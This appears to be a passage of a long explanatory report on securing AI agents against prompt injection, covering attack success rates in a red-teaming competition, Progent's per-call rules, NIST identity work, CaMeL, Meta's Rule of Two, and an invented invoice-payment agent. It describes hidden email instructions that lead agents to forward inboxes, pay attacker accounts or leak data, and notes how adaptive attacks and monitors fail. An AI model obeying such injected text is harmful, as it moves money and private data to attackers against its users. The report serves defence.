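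The published rates are also lower because an attack counts as successful only if the agent hides the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its final answer met the rules in about 53 per cent of those cases, which gives the published 8.5 per cent. For payments, the 16 per cent matters more, because the money is gone whether or not the agent reports it. The more robust models carried out the harmful action in 1 to 3 per cent of attempts.

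Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on this type of attack, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, but they may be able to try more often. If each email had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 different emails would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The models in the competition date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model.

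### Progent and rules for each tool call

Some injections will succeed, so it matters how many harmful actions narrow permissions can stop. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules before the call takes effect. Each rule names a tool and the values the agent may pass to it, and Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. The check is ordinary software without a language model, so an injection cannot manipulate it.

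In the main example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks that Alice's email lists for this week. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The email requests a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's own Slack account, so the rules expand to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call and the agent finishes the summary.

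Nobody could write such rules by hand for each request, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes after each tool result. This model reads the same hostile text as the agent and may be fooled by it. Progent therefore passes each proposal to a solver, a program that checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones refused. If they would, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect immediately.

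| Test and model | Attacks that succeed without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Agent Security Bench is a second set of tests, with ten kinds of agent. Meta-SecAlign is a model trained to resist injection. In all these tests, Progent approved every proposed expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. The last two rows show that the rules are still useful with a model that resists most injections by itself.

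Shi and colleagues found that, depending on the model, agents completed as many ordinary tasks as before or marginally fewer. During attacks they completed more, probably because the injections no longer diverted them. With a less detailed defence, which chooses a set of tools at the start and ignores the values passed to them, agents completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded. Such a defence has to either remove the email tool or let the agent email anyone.

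Most of the attacks behind these results came from the fixed sets in the two tests, and the January 2025 experiment showed how misleading such sets can be. But Shi and colleagues also tried three kinds of attack aimed at Progent itself, including an automated one, and success rates rose only marginally. On Agent Security Bench, most of the attacks that still succeeded involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions were so close to those of legitimate tools that they might have fooled a person too.

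*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that hand-written rules are prone to error and that the model that updates the rules may loosen them after reading hostile text. The solver addresses the second problem only if someone reviews the expansions before approving them.

The same paper points out that Progent covers tool calls but not the text of an agent's answers, which Shi and colleagues also acknowledge. EchoLeak sent data out inside an answer, and the user's program fetched the image, so Progent would have had no suspicious call to refuse. A developer could close this gap by treating any request for an outside image as a tool call with its own rule, but would first have to notice that the program loads images. ShadowLeak would have been easier to catch because that agent used its browsing tool, but someone would still have had to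 write a rule about which addresses a research agent may visit.

### Whether useful agents need broad permissions

The main objection to least privilege is that narrow permissions would remove most of an agent's value. People use agents because they don't want to plan every step, but a research agent, for example, will keep stopping to ask if it may use only what somebody foresaw.

The best evidence against this comes from the rule changes in Progent. On AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of the changes expanded an agent's permissions and so needed approval. The user's request usually made clear which actions the task would involve. An agent may need dozens of permissions over a year but only a few for any one task.

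The 6 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. The other 94 per cent includes updates that left the rules unchanged. Shi and colleagues also allowed all agents in these tests to use non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, so agents could look things up without an expansion of their permissions. The figure is therefore mainly evidence that agents can manage with narrow permissions to change or send things, and much less about permissions to read, which were the ones that mattered in EchoLeak. On Agent Security Bench, agents had no such general allowance and still completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent, which is some evidence that read permissions can be narrower too.

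Approving even a small percentage of rule changes can be a lot of work. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests a day and the rules change five times during each. If 6 per cent of the changes need approval, somebody has to approve or reject 300 a day, and will probably stop reading them carefully. Shi and colleagues let users approve expansions automatically for chosen tools, such as those that read trusted local data, which would leave fewer changes to review.

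The objection is strongest for open-ended work. Nobody can list in advance which websites a research agent will need, and a short list would make the agent useless. But most of that research does not require the user's private mail, so a company can allow broad browsing if it removes the agent's access to the mailbox during the task. The objection is weak for an agent that does the same job every day, such as paying invoices, because people can work out its permissions once and write them down.

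### What the invoice agent can lose

Under David C's first rule, the company can calculate the potential loss from the invented invoice agent without estimating how often injections succeed. It assumes that an attacker controls the payment tool and calculates how much the attacker could take. If the tool enforces only the two caps and accepts any account number, the attacker can make 40 payments a day of 5,000 euros each, for a daily total of 200,000 euros. If nobody checks the payments for five working days, the loss is 1 million euros.

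Now the company adds two controls. The first is a list of approved payees and their account numbers, which the agent cannot edit. The second requires each payment to match the amount of an open order with the supplier being paid, and closes the order once the tool has paid it. In this example, the company has 50 open orders of 1,500 euros each, with no more than two from any supplier.

| Controls in the payment tool | Most the agent can pay in a day | Most an outsider can take | Most a dishonest supplier can take |
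|---|---|---|---|
| The two caps | €200,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Caps and approved payees | €200,000 | €0 | €200,000 |
| Caps, approved payees and open orders | €60,000 | €0 | €3,000 |

The list of payees stops an outsider from receiving money, but it does not stop the agent from paying approved suppliers the wrong amounts. An approved supplier could write an email that makes the agent pay it 40 times. Matching payments to orders, and closing each order once it is paid, limits the supplier to its own two orders, or 3,000 euros. If orders stayed open after payment, the agent could pay the same one 40 times, and the supplier could take 60,000 euros.

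The company will owe most of the remaining 60,000 euros anyway. If an attacker makes the agent pay it 30 days early and the company could have earned 5 per cent a year on it, the company loses about 247 euros. The 3,000 euros matters more if the supplier never delivers the goods. Checking the delivery record before each payment, as the company originally required, would prevent that loss if the record is correct.

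The calculation also depends on the list of payees. If an attacker can persuade someone to change a supplier's account number, payments that match their orders will go to the attacker, up to 60,000 euros a day. The zeros in the table are therefore only as reliable as the procedure for changing an account, which is why an employee approves each change.

The three controls limit what the agent pays, but they don't ensure that it pays suppliers on time. An attacker could use up the day's 40 payments on orders that are not yet due, so that an urgent invoice has to wait. Instructions in an email could also stop the agent from paying a particular supplier. Because permissions can't make the agent pay, the company would need a separate alert for overdue invoices.

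Payments can also leak information. Suppose the agent writes a line of text to the recipient with each payment. A supplier could send an email that makes the agent look up a competitor's contract and put the competitor's price in that line. The payment would still have the right amount, payee and order. As in EchoLeak, the data would leave through a feature that nobody thought of as a way to send data. The payment tool can prevent this by filling in the line itself with the invoice number.

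David C's second rule would deal with the cause. While the agent is processing a supplier's email, the contract tool would return only that supplier's contracts, so the agent would have no competitor's price to reveal. This limit would barely affect the agent's work, because paying one supplier's invoice never requires another supplier's contract. The software would have to identify which supplier the agent is dealing with and check that the email really came from that supplier, since the sender's name on an email is easy to forge.

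## Zero trust and NIST's work on the identity of agents

Narrow permissions work only if the software that enforces them can identify who is making each request and on whose behalf. NIST has two relevant projects, one adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI and the other applying existing identity standards to agents. Both are based on the assumption that the older controls mostly fit but need adjusting. So far the second project has produced much more about agents.

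### Adapting the SP 800-53 catalogue to AI

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. US federal agencies must apply it, and many other organisations choose to. In August 2025 NIST announced that it would write overlays of the catalogue for AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance made by tailoring a standard set. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, tailoring can include selecting controls from the catalogue, modifying them, adding guidance for a particular kind of system, or filling in values that the catalogue leaves open.

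NIST first called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name does not mean the project now concerns more powerful systems.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays: for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents that work together, and AI developers. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that NIST planned a public draft of the first overlay in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. A copy of the project's page dated 2 December 2026 still links only an annotated outline for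 predictive AI, released in January for discussion at a workshop, and no overlay for agents.

NIST thus began with systems that score loan applications or sort CVs, which are very different from agents. The page's examples of components to protect (training and test data, model weights and configuration settings) are also the usual ones for securing a model. An organisation that wants to apply SP 800-53 to an agent today has to tailor the controls itself.

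The table shows what that might involve for the invented invoice agent. The middle column paraphrases the controls, and the last column gives example tailoring that does not come from NIST.

| Control | What it requires of any system | Tailored to the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | The system enforces the access that the organisation has approved | The payment tool enforces the rules on every call, and instructions to the model do not count as enforcement |
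| AC-5, separation of duties | The organisation decides which duties to divide between people and sets access to match | The rule covers agents too: an agent that prepares a change of account cannot approve it, and neither can a second agent that relies on the same email |
| AC-6, least privilege | Users, and programs acting for them, get only the access their work needs | The agent can read a supplier's contracts only while that supplier has an open invoice |
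| The audit (AU) controls | The system records what happened and who was responsible, and protects the records | Each entry names the agent, the task, the values passed to the tool and the text that was in the prompt, and the agent cannot write to the log |

AC-3 (access enforcement) hardly changes for agents, because it already concerns what the system enforces. AC-5 (separation of duties) requires a new judgement about when two agents are independent enough to check each other. AC-6 (least privilege) is harder still to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps.

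Audit controls need to be extended the most. A conventional record would show that the agent called the payment tool at 10:14, but it might not show that an email the agent read at 10:13 caused a bad payment. NIST seems to recognise this problem. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI, and may extend its log-management guidance to cover where data came from and what evidence investigators need.

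### From an identity to a decision on each call

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and documents how it built them. In February 2026 it proposed to do this for agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list the standards they are considering and ask readers several dozen questions. One, which AC-6 also raises, is how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses.

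The proposal covers agents that a company runs for itself and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It also excludes systems that only retrieve documents to help a model answer. Copilot worked much like one of these systems in the EchoLeak attack, so a project with this scope would probably not have covered that case.

The invoice agent can illustrate how the standards would fit together, though Booth and colleagues do not set out a finished design. The example needs a user who can delegate authority to the agent, which has so far worked from suppliers' emails without a user. Suppose, then, that an accountant now starts each day's payment run.

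The agent first needs its own identity. SPIFFE is a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs. Software that implements it, such as SPIRE, checks the program (for instance, which machine it is running on) and then gives it a credential, which the agent uses to prove its identity to other systems. When the company retires the agent, it revokes the identity. SCIM, another standard on NIST's list, can pass that change on to every system where the agent had an account, a step the ETSI standard leaves out.

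Many people skip this step and give the agent their own password, or run it under their own account on a laptop. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" because it destroys accountability. If an accountant and an agent share an account, the log shows that the account made a payment, but not which of them made it.

Next, the accountant delegates authority to the agent through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. The accountant signs in to the company's authorisation server and approves the payment run, and the server issues the agent a token, a signed statement of what the agent may do. Attribit ID, a website about agent identity, describes a draft extension to OAuth in which the token names both the user and, in a field called "act", the agent.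 Booth and colleagues do not mention this draft, but they want to link each agent to a specific user. A token with both names lets the payment tool refuse anything that either the user or the agent is not allowed to do.

The token can also narrow the authority. An older kind of token might carry only the permission "payments", while an extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows limits such as payments of up to 5,000 euros to suppliers with open invoices. The server can make the token valid only at the payment tool and for ten minutes.

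A stolen token is still a danger during those ten minutes, because a bearer token works for anyone who holds it. A further extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), makes the sender prove that it holds a private key, so a token copied from a log file is useless by itself. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. If the invoice agent passes work to a second agent, a specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry the original context along, so that the second agent gets less authority than the first.

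The last step happens each time the model outputs a payment request. The payment tool holds the call and sends the details to a policy decision point: the agent, accountant, supplier, amount and contract. AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, gives this exchange a standard format. The decision point compares the details with the written policy and returns yes or no, and the tool then pays or refuses. Next Generation Access Control, also on NIST's list, lets an event change the policy; for example, a payment can close the order. No language model takes part in the decision, so text in an email cannot override the policy.

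Most of these parts exist, but not all are mature or widely deployed. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people and agents expect detailed answers from identity systems whose use and deployment are "still maturing". Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises responses to a separate NIST request about agent security, found agreement that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some respondents sell identity products, so they have a commercial interest in promoting identity.

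NIST has since set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that one principle is to separate an agent's permissions from its own choices about which actions to attempt. It also reports NIST's admission that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the NCCoE outlined a demonstration in a software development setting. The final product will be a guide based on laboratory work, but NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments in mid-November. Companies therefore have a fairly clear plan to follow, but not yet a full example that NIST has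 built and documented.

### What per-request checks add in the support-ticket scenario

The six agencies' joint guidance describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over an outside scheduling component in a support-ticket system. Afterwards, the agent that sorts the tickets keeps relying on a permission it stored at start-up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this a stale "allow" decision. To prevent it, they recommend that a central policy decision point verify identity and authorisation for every request.

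An invented example shows the difference. The system starts at midnight each night. The attacker takes over the component at 11:00 and makes one call a second. At 11:20 the security team notices and withdraws the component's permissions.

| When the system checks permissions | Calls before the team notices | Calls after the team withdraws the permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at start-up | 1,200 | 45,600, until the restart at midnight |
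| When a ten-minute token expires | 1,200 | Up to 600 |
| On each request | 1,200 | 0 |

Short-lived tokens provide most of the benefit, and checking each request provides the rest. Neither helps during the first 20 minutes, when the component still has its permissions and nobody knows that anything is wrong.

A check on each request can reduce the damage in those 20 minutes if the policy considers more than identity. The company could allow account lookups only for customers with an open ticket. If 30 customers have one, the attacker can reach 30 accounts instead of all of them. A check at start-up cannot apply this rule, because nobody knows at midnight which customers will open a ticket during the day.

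In the agencies' scenario, the attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Giving each agent a separate identity makes this harder. If the refund tool accepts requests only from the refund agent, it will reject even a valid credential for the ticket agent. The attacker would have to steal the refund agent's credential or get that agent to make the request.

Per-request checks also make the company depend on the decision point. If it stops working, the agents either stop too or continue unchecked. The agencies recommend failing safe, which means stopping. A company may find this hard to accept when its customer support goes down, so it would be sensible to choose between the two beforehand.

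### Why a hijacked agent passes every identity check

Suppose a supplier's email makes the invoice agent request a payment of 4,900 euros to a new account, and the payment tool accepts any account number. The money goes to the attacker even though the request correctly passes every check: the agent's credential is genuine, the accountant did start the payment run, the token is four minutes old and permits payments up to 5,000 euros, and the private key matches.

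The joint guidance includes a stricter identity check, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. The hijacked agent also passes this check, because the attacker changed only something the program read.

SpruceID, a company that makes digital identity software, compared prompt injection to a presentation attack on a biometric system, such as holding a photograph up to a camera that checks faces. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a better camera can look for signs of a living face, while an email that hijacks an agent may contain only ordinary sentences.

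NIST does not claim that identity solves this. Booth and colleagues ask both how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit its effects afterwards, and Biometric Update reports that the October principles call for several controls in combination against the confused deputy problem. One reader commented under NIST's August post that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. That is true of a permission such as "make payments", but much less true of "pay order 1047, for 1,500 euros, to the account on record", which leaves an attacker very little to choose. How well identity checks protect a company therefore depends largely on how detailed the permissions behind them are.

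Whether an agent was hijacked or misbehaved by itself also affects how organisations classify an incident. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" action by an agent, and count anything a prompt injection causes as instructed. The 4,900-euro payment would therefore not count as a control incident, though it could still be an ordinary cyber security incident. An investigator might need to find the email before being able to classify the payment.

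### The evidence for three remedies

The joint guidance and the responses to NIST contain three main proposals for detecting a hijacked agent that has a valid identity. Support for them varies considerably.

The first is to sign the task. The agencies recommend cryptographically signing commands and checking the integrity of task definitions and constraints. SpruceID similarly proposed turning authorisation policies into signed documents that any system can verify. For the invoice agent, the accountant's software would sign a description of the day's run, and the decision point would check the signature and compare each payment with the description.

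Signatures rest on well-tested cryptography and reliably reveal whether somebody altered the task on its way from the accountant to the decision point, which is useful when one agent passes work to another. But the supplier's email changes how the model carries out the task, not the task description, so the signature stays valid. A signed list of twelve invoices would stop the payment to the new account, though most of that protection comes from the list rather than the signature. A signed instruction to "pay what we owe suppliers" would stop almost nothing. The agencies give no measurements for this recommendation, and SpruceID's comment is a vendor's proposal, so the case for signed tasks rests on reasoning about how they would work.

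The second remedy is a policy that takes context into account. Booth and colleagues ask whether policies can change automatically when an agent gets access to new tools or combines data from several sources. They also want to track where an agent's inputs came from, so that a policy can depend on their source. For example, a rule might bar the agent from paying into an account whose number first appeared in an email.

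This remedy has the best evidence of the three, although the evidence is indirect. Shi and colleagues tested Progent, a rule system that takes some context into account by changing its rules as the task proceeds. It stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The tests did not cover rules about where data came from, and they used tool calls in simulated environments, not a company's identity system. Still, they suggest that a decision point with detailed, up-to-date rules can stop most hijacked calls.

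The context also has to come from a source the agent cannot influence. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A truthful statement of intent could help a policy distinguish a routine payment from an unusual one, but a hijacked agent can falsely claim to be paying a routine invoice. Contract and delivery records are better sources, provided the agent cannot edit them.

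When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow a request, the system can ask a person, but NIST's August post warns against doing this too often. Attackers have long exploited "MFA fatigue" by sending a user so many login prompts that the user eventually approves one. An agent that keeps asking for access trains its user to click "allow" in the same way. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one possible answer. The accountant would approve the twelve payments together before the run instead of answering twelve prompts, and could then sign the approved plan as the task.

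The third remedy is to monitor the agent's behaviour. The agencies suggest comparing an agent's activity with its normal pattern, and its current objective with the approved one. They also suggest flagging any difference between what an agent says it will do and what it does. An alert could automatically pause the agent or reduce its permissions.

The agencies themselves acknowledge that detection tools are tuned to recognise normal behaviour, so they may miss somebody who acts under a trusted agent's identity. Agents can also work faster than people can watch them. A payment of 4,900 euros to a supplier is routine for the invoice agent, so a monitor would need some other clue to flag it, such as the new account number. A simple rule in the payment tool could use the same clue without estimating what is normal.

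False alarms add to the difficulty. Suppose that a large company's agents make 10,000 payments a day and that attackers caused ten of them. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the honest payments raises about 109 alarms a day. Staff would have to examine roughly twelve alarms for each real attack they found. That much checking may be worthwhile for payments, but it would be hard to keep up for every file an agent opens.

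The agencies publish no detection rates for monitors. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October practices advise operators to attack their own monitors, using both people and AI systems, to find out what the monitors miss. The practices also suggest canaries, which are decoys that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch. Any contact with a canary is suspicious, which avoids much of the false-alarm problem. The invoice agent's database could contain an invented supplier whose contract nobody should open. That would expose an attacker who makes the agent search all the contracts, but not one who only asks it for a payment.

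A monitor could also watch the server that issues tokens, which is outside the agent. A sudden run of requests for new tokens or wider permissions would be visible there even if the agent's own account of its work looked normal. The email asking for 4,900 euros would not cause such requests, because the agent already holds the only token it needs.

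## Segregation of duties in two designs, CaMeL and the Rule of Two

Segregation of duties does not depend on detecting a hijacked agent, which identity checks and monitors can both miss. Two designs from 2025 apply this control to agents. CaMeL splits one agent into parts that receive different information. The Rule of Two restricts which powers an agent may combine, and brings in a person when the agent needs them all.

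### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in April 2023. In that pattern, a planning model receives the user's request and decides which tools to call, but it never sees the contents of emails, files or web pages. A separate reading model processes those contents and has no tools.

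*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in the pattern. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planning model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But the reading model extracts the address from the notes, and hidden instructions there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then takes the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

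CaMeL adds an interpreter, ordinary software between the models and the tools. The planning model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter runs the program, calls the tools itself and tags every value. The tags record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags capabilities, but they differ from Hardy's capabilities, which authorise their holder to use a file.

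Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function written in advance. The policy receives the name of the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. The interpreter therefore acts as a policy decision point that has a record of where each value came from, which an ordinary identity system lacks.

### One invoice through CaMeL

Suppose that an accountant asks the invented invoice agent to pay the invoice that Brook Paper, a supplier, emailed this morning. The planning model sees the request and a description of the tools, and writes this program:

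1. Fetch this morning's email from Brook Paper.
2. Have the reading model extract the amount and the account number.
3. Pay that amount to that account.

The real invoice is for 1,500 euros. An attacker who has broken into Brook Paper's mailbox has added hidden text with three demands. The company's policy requires account numbers to come from the contract record.

| What the hidden text demands | What happens |
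|---|---|
| Send all contracts to the attacker | Nothing, because the program has no such step and the reading model has no tools |
| Pay into a new account | The reading model returns the new number, but its tag shows that it came from the email, so the interpreter refuses the payment |
| Pay 4,900 euros instead of 1,500 | The reading model returns 4,900, and the policy on account numbers does not stop it |

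The contracts are safe because the planning model wrote the program before anything opened the email. The protection comes from what each model can see and do, so it matters little whether the two are different models or copies of the same one.

The policy on account numbers would also block an honest version of this payment, because the interpreter checks where the number came from, not whether it is correct. The accountant would have to approve the payment, or the planning model would have to write a better program that takes the number from the contract record. *The LLMbda Calculus*, a 2026 formal analysis of agents, has a similar example. The injection there cannot change the subject or body of an outgoing message, but the recipient's address keeps its untrusted tag because the reading model took it from an email.

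The invoice amount is harder to protect because it normally comes from the supplier. A policy that blocked every amount found in an email would stop the agent from working, so the company needs a different control, such as comparing the amount with the open order.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, which Shi and colleagues also used to test Progent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a later test of CaMeL on the full AgentDojo set. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw and Progent each completed 59, but at least 20 attacks succeeded against Progent. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code for the test, so CaMeL may perform better than these results suggest.

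In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. When every agent ran CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. The drop therefore seems to shrink as models get better at planning, although it is still large for commercial use.

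CaMeL has this drawback mainly because the planning model has to write a program for data it will never see. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out how to use it. CaMeL's planning model needs a description of the output's format beforehand, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both of their tests. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) also points out that in designs of this kind, the reading model returns no context to the planning model. If Brook Paper's email says that the invoice replaces an earlier one, the planning model never receives that information and cannot change its plan.

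Zero successful attacks on a fixed test is usually weak evidence, but it is more convincing for CaMeL because an attacker's email cannot add a step to a program that already exists, however it is worded. This does not rule out attacks that change the values the program uses.

### Attacks that CaMeL does not stop

Outside text can still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, if the program pays urgent invoices today and other invoices on their due date, a supplier can get paid early by marking an invoice "urgent".

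Private data can also leak through a refusal. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent that answers an email and can read the user's private notes. Without tags, an injection can make the reading model quote the notes in the reply, which the agent then sends. With tags, the interpreter marks the reply as private and a policy can block it. But an attacker who can see the contents of the blocked request may still learn about the notes. Showing only the name of the blocked tool is harmless. A company should be careful about what it includes in error messages to a supplier whose payment the agent could not make.

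CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, even when the user is the attacker. The planning model would treat the insider's request to the six agencies' patching agent as legitimate, and might well include deleting the firewall logs in its program. Only a policy about log files would block the deletion.

Someone has to write and maintain these policies, a burden that Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. They also expect some users to tire of approving exceptions. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence against prompt injection that does not rely on more AI. Even so, he is nervous about any system that requires users to think about security policies, which he finds difficult himself after two decades in application security.

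CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' 2026 extension of CaMeL, makes some policies easier to express. CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches a tool call, so an agent may do a lot of work before the interpreter refuses the last step. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of every path the agent could take, and a model checker (software that searches all the paths) compares the map with rules such as "no payment before the delivery check". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the program.

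Nikolaou and colleagues' rules can also require that something eventually happens, which permissions cannot do. For the invoice agent, a rule could require every path through the program to end in either a payment or an alert to the accountant. The rule would not guarantee payment, since the bank's system might be down when the program runs. CaMeLoT also treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe programs.

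*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the separation to agents that operate a computer. It leaves out CaMeL's security policies and instead restricts calls to the reading model and adds redundant checks inside that model. This protects the plan but gives weaker assurance that nobody has manipulated the values in it.

### The Rule of Two and the invoice agent

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, is much easier to adopt because it does not need a special interpreter. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

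- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the company must have another reliable way to validate them. In a new session, the model starts with an empty context, so nothing it read earlier remains in its prompt.

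The invoice agent has all three properties. It reads suppliers' emails, has access to contracts and the payment system, and makes payments. Without human approval, it has to give up one of the three.

| Properties kept | What the agent can still do | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Look up contracts and make payments | The agent cannot read suppliers' emails |
| A and C | Read emails and reply to them | The agent cannot see contracts or reach the payment system |
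| A and B | Read emails, look up contracts and draft payments | An employee has to approve up to 40 payments a day |

**B and C.** Meta suggests limiting an agent of this type to trustworthy senders, such as close friends for a personal email assistant. Suppliers do not qualify, because a supplier may be dishonest or lose control of its mailbox. The company could instead have suppliers enter the order number and amount in an online form that accepts only digits. A supplier could then give a false amount but could not write instructions to the model. However, ordinary software could probably process such a form without an agent.

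An agent with properties **A and C** cannot pay invoices, because the payment system is sensitive. It could acknowledge emails and answer general questions, but an attacker could still make it send suppliers false information, for example that their invoices will be paid late.

**A and B.** This is the most natural choice for the company, because the agent does the reading and an employee makes the final decision. The company also has to make sure the agent cannot communicate by a less obvious route, such as the automatically loaded image in the EchoLeak attack.

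Meta does not specify how narrow an action has to be before it stops counting as C, so two companies could classify the same agent differently. In one of Meta's examples, an email agent that has A and B may send messages to trusted recipients without approval. By the same logic, the invoice agent might be allowed to pay approved suppliers for open orders. That seems reasonable for this agent, because those limits reduce what a dishonest supplier can take to 3,000 euros in the earlier calculation.

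### Criticism of the Rule of Two

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (writing as simonw, 2025) initially praised Meta's Rule of Two. His "lethal trifecta" warns against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication, but it covers only data theft. Meta's rule extends it to cover harmful changes too.

He soon objected, in an addition that simonw also posted to an online discussion, that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent with this combination reads hostile text and can change things, so it may cause harm even without access to private data. Adding an exception for this pair would fix the problem but complicate the rule.

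One of the rule's authors agreed in the discussion that the concern was valid, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The author explained that the rule is a minimum requirement, not a sufficient one. B also covers sensitive systems that contain no private data, so an agent without B should only be able to change things that matter little to security.

This answers the objection mostly by definition. If an agent with A and C causes serious harm, the company must have misjudged which systems were sensitive. The rule is then consistent, but it depends on a judgement that companies often get wrong. A supplier mailbox might not look sensitive until an agent uses it to send 300 suppliers a false delivery address.

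Some useful agents also need all three properties when nobody is available to approve their actions. Meta accepts that the rule fits background processes poorly and is researching whether other AI systems could supervise them. Meta also warns that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that companies still need least privilege.

The rule's premise has good support. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues that simonw describes in the same article, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. A company that relies on a filter to make A harmless would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

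### Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend dividing duties between agents. Their joint guidance suggests roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries, consensus mechanisms and delegations that expire. It does not define these roles in detail, but their names suggest how they correspond to the two designs.

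| Duty | CaMeL | Rule of Two | Joint guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the work | Planning model | Not specified | Orchestrator |
| Read outside material | Reading model | An agent with A | Reader |
| Act on other systems | Interpreter | An agent with C | Actuator |
| Check the action | Written policy | A person, if the agent has A, B and C | Other agents, and also a person when the stakes are high |

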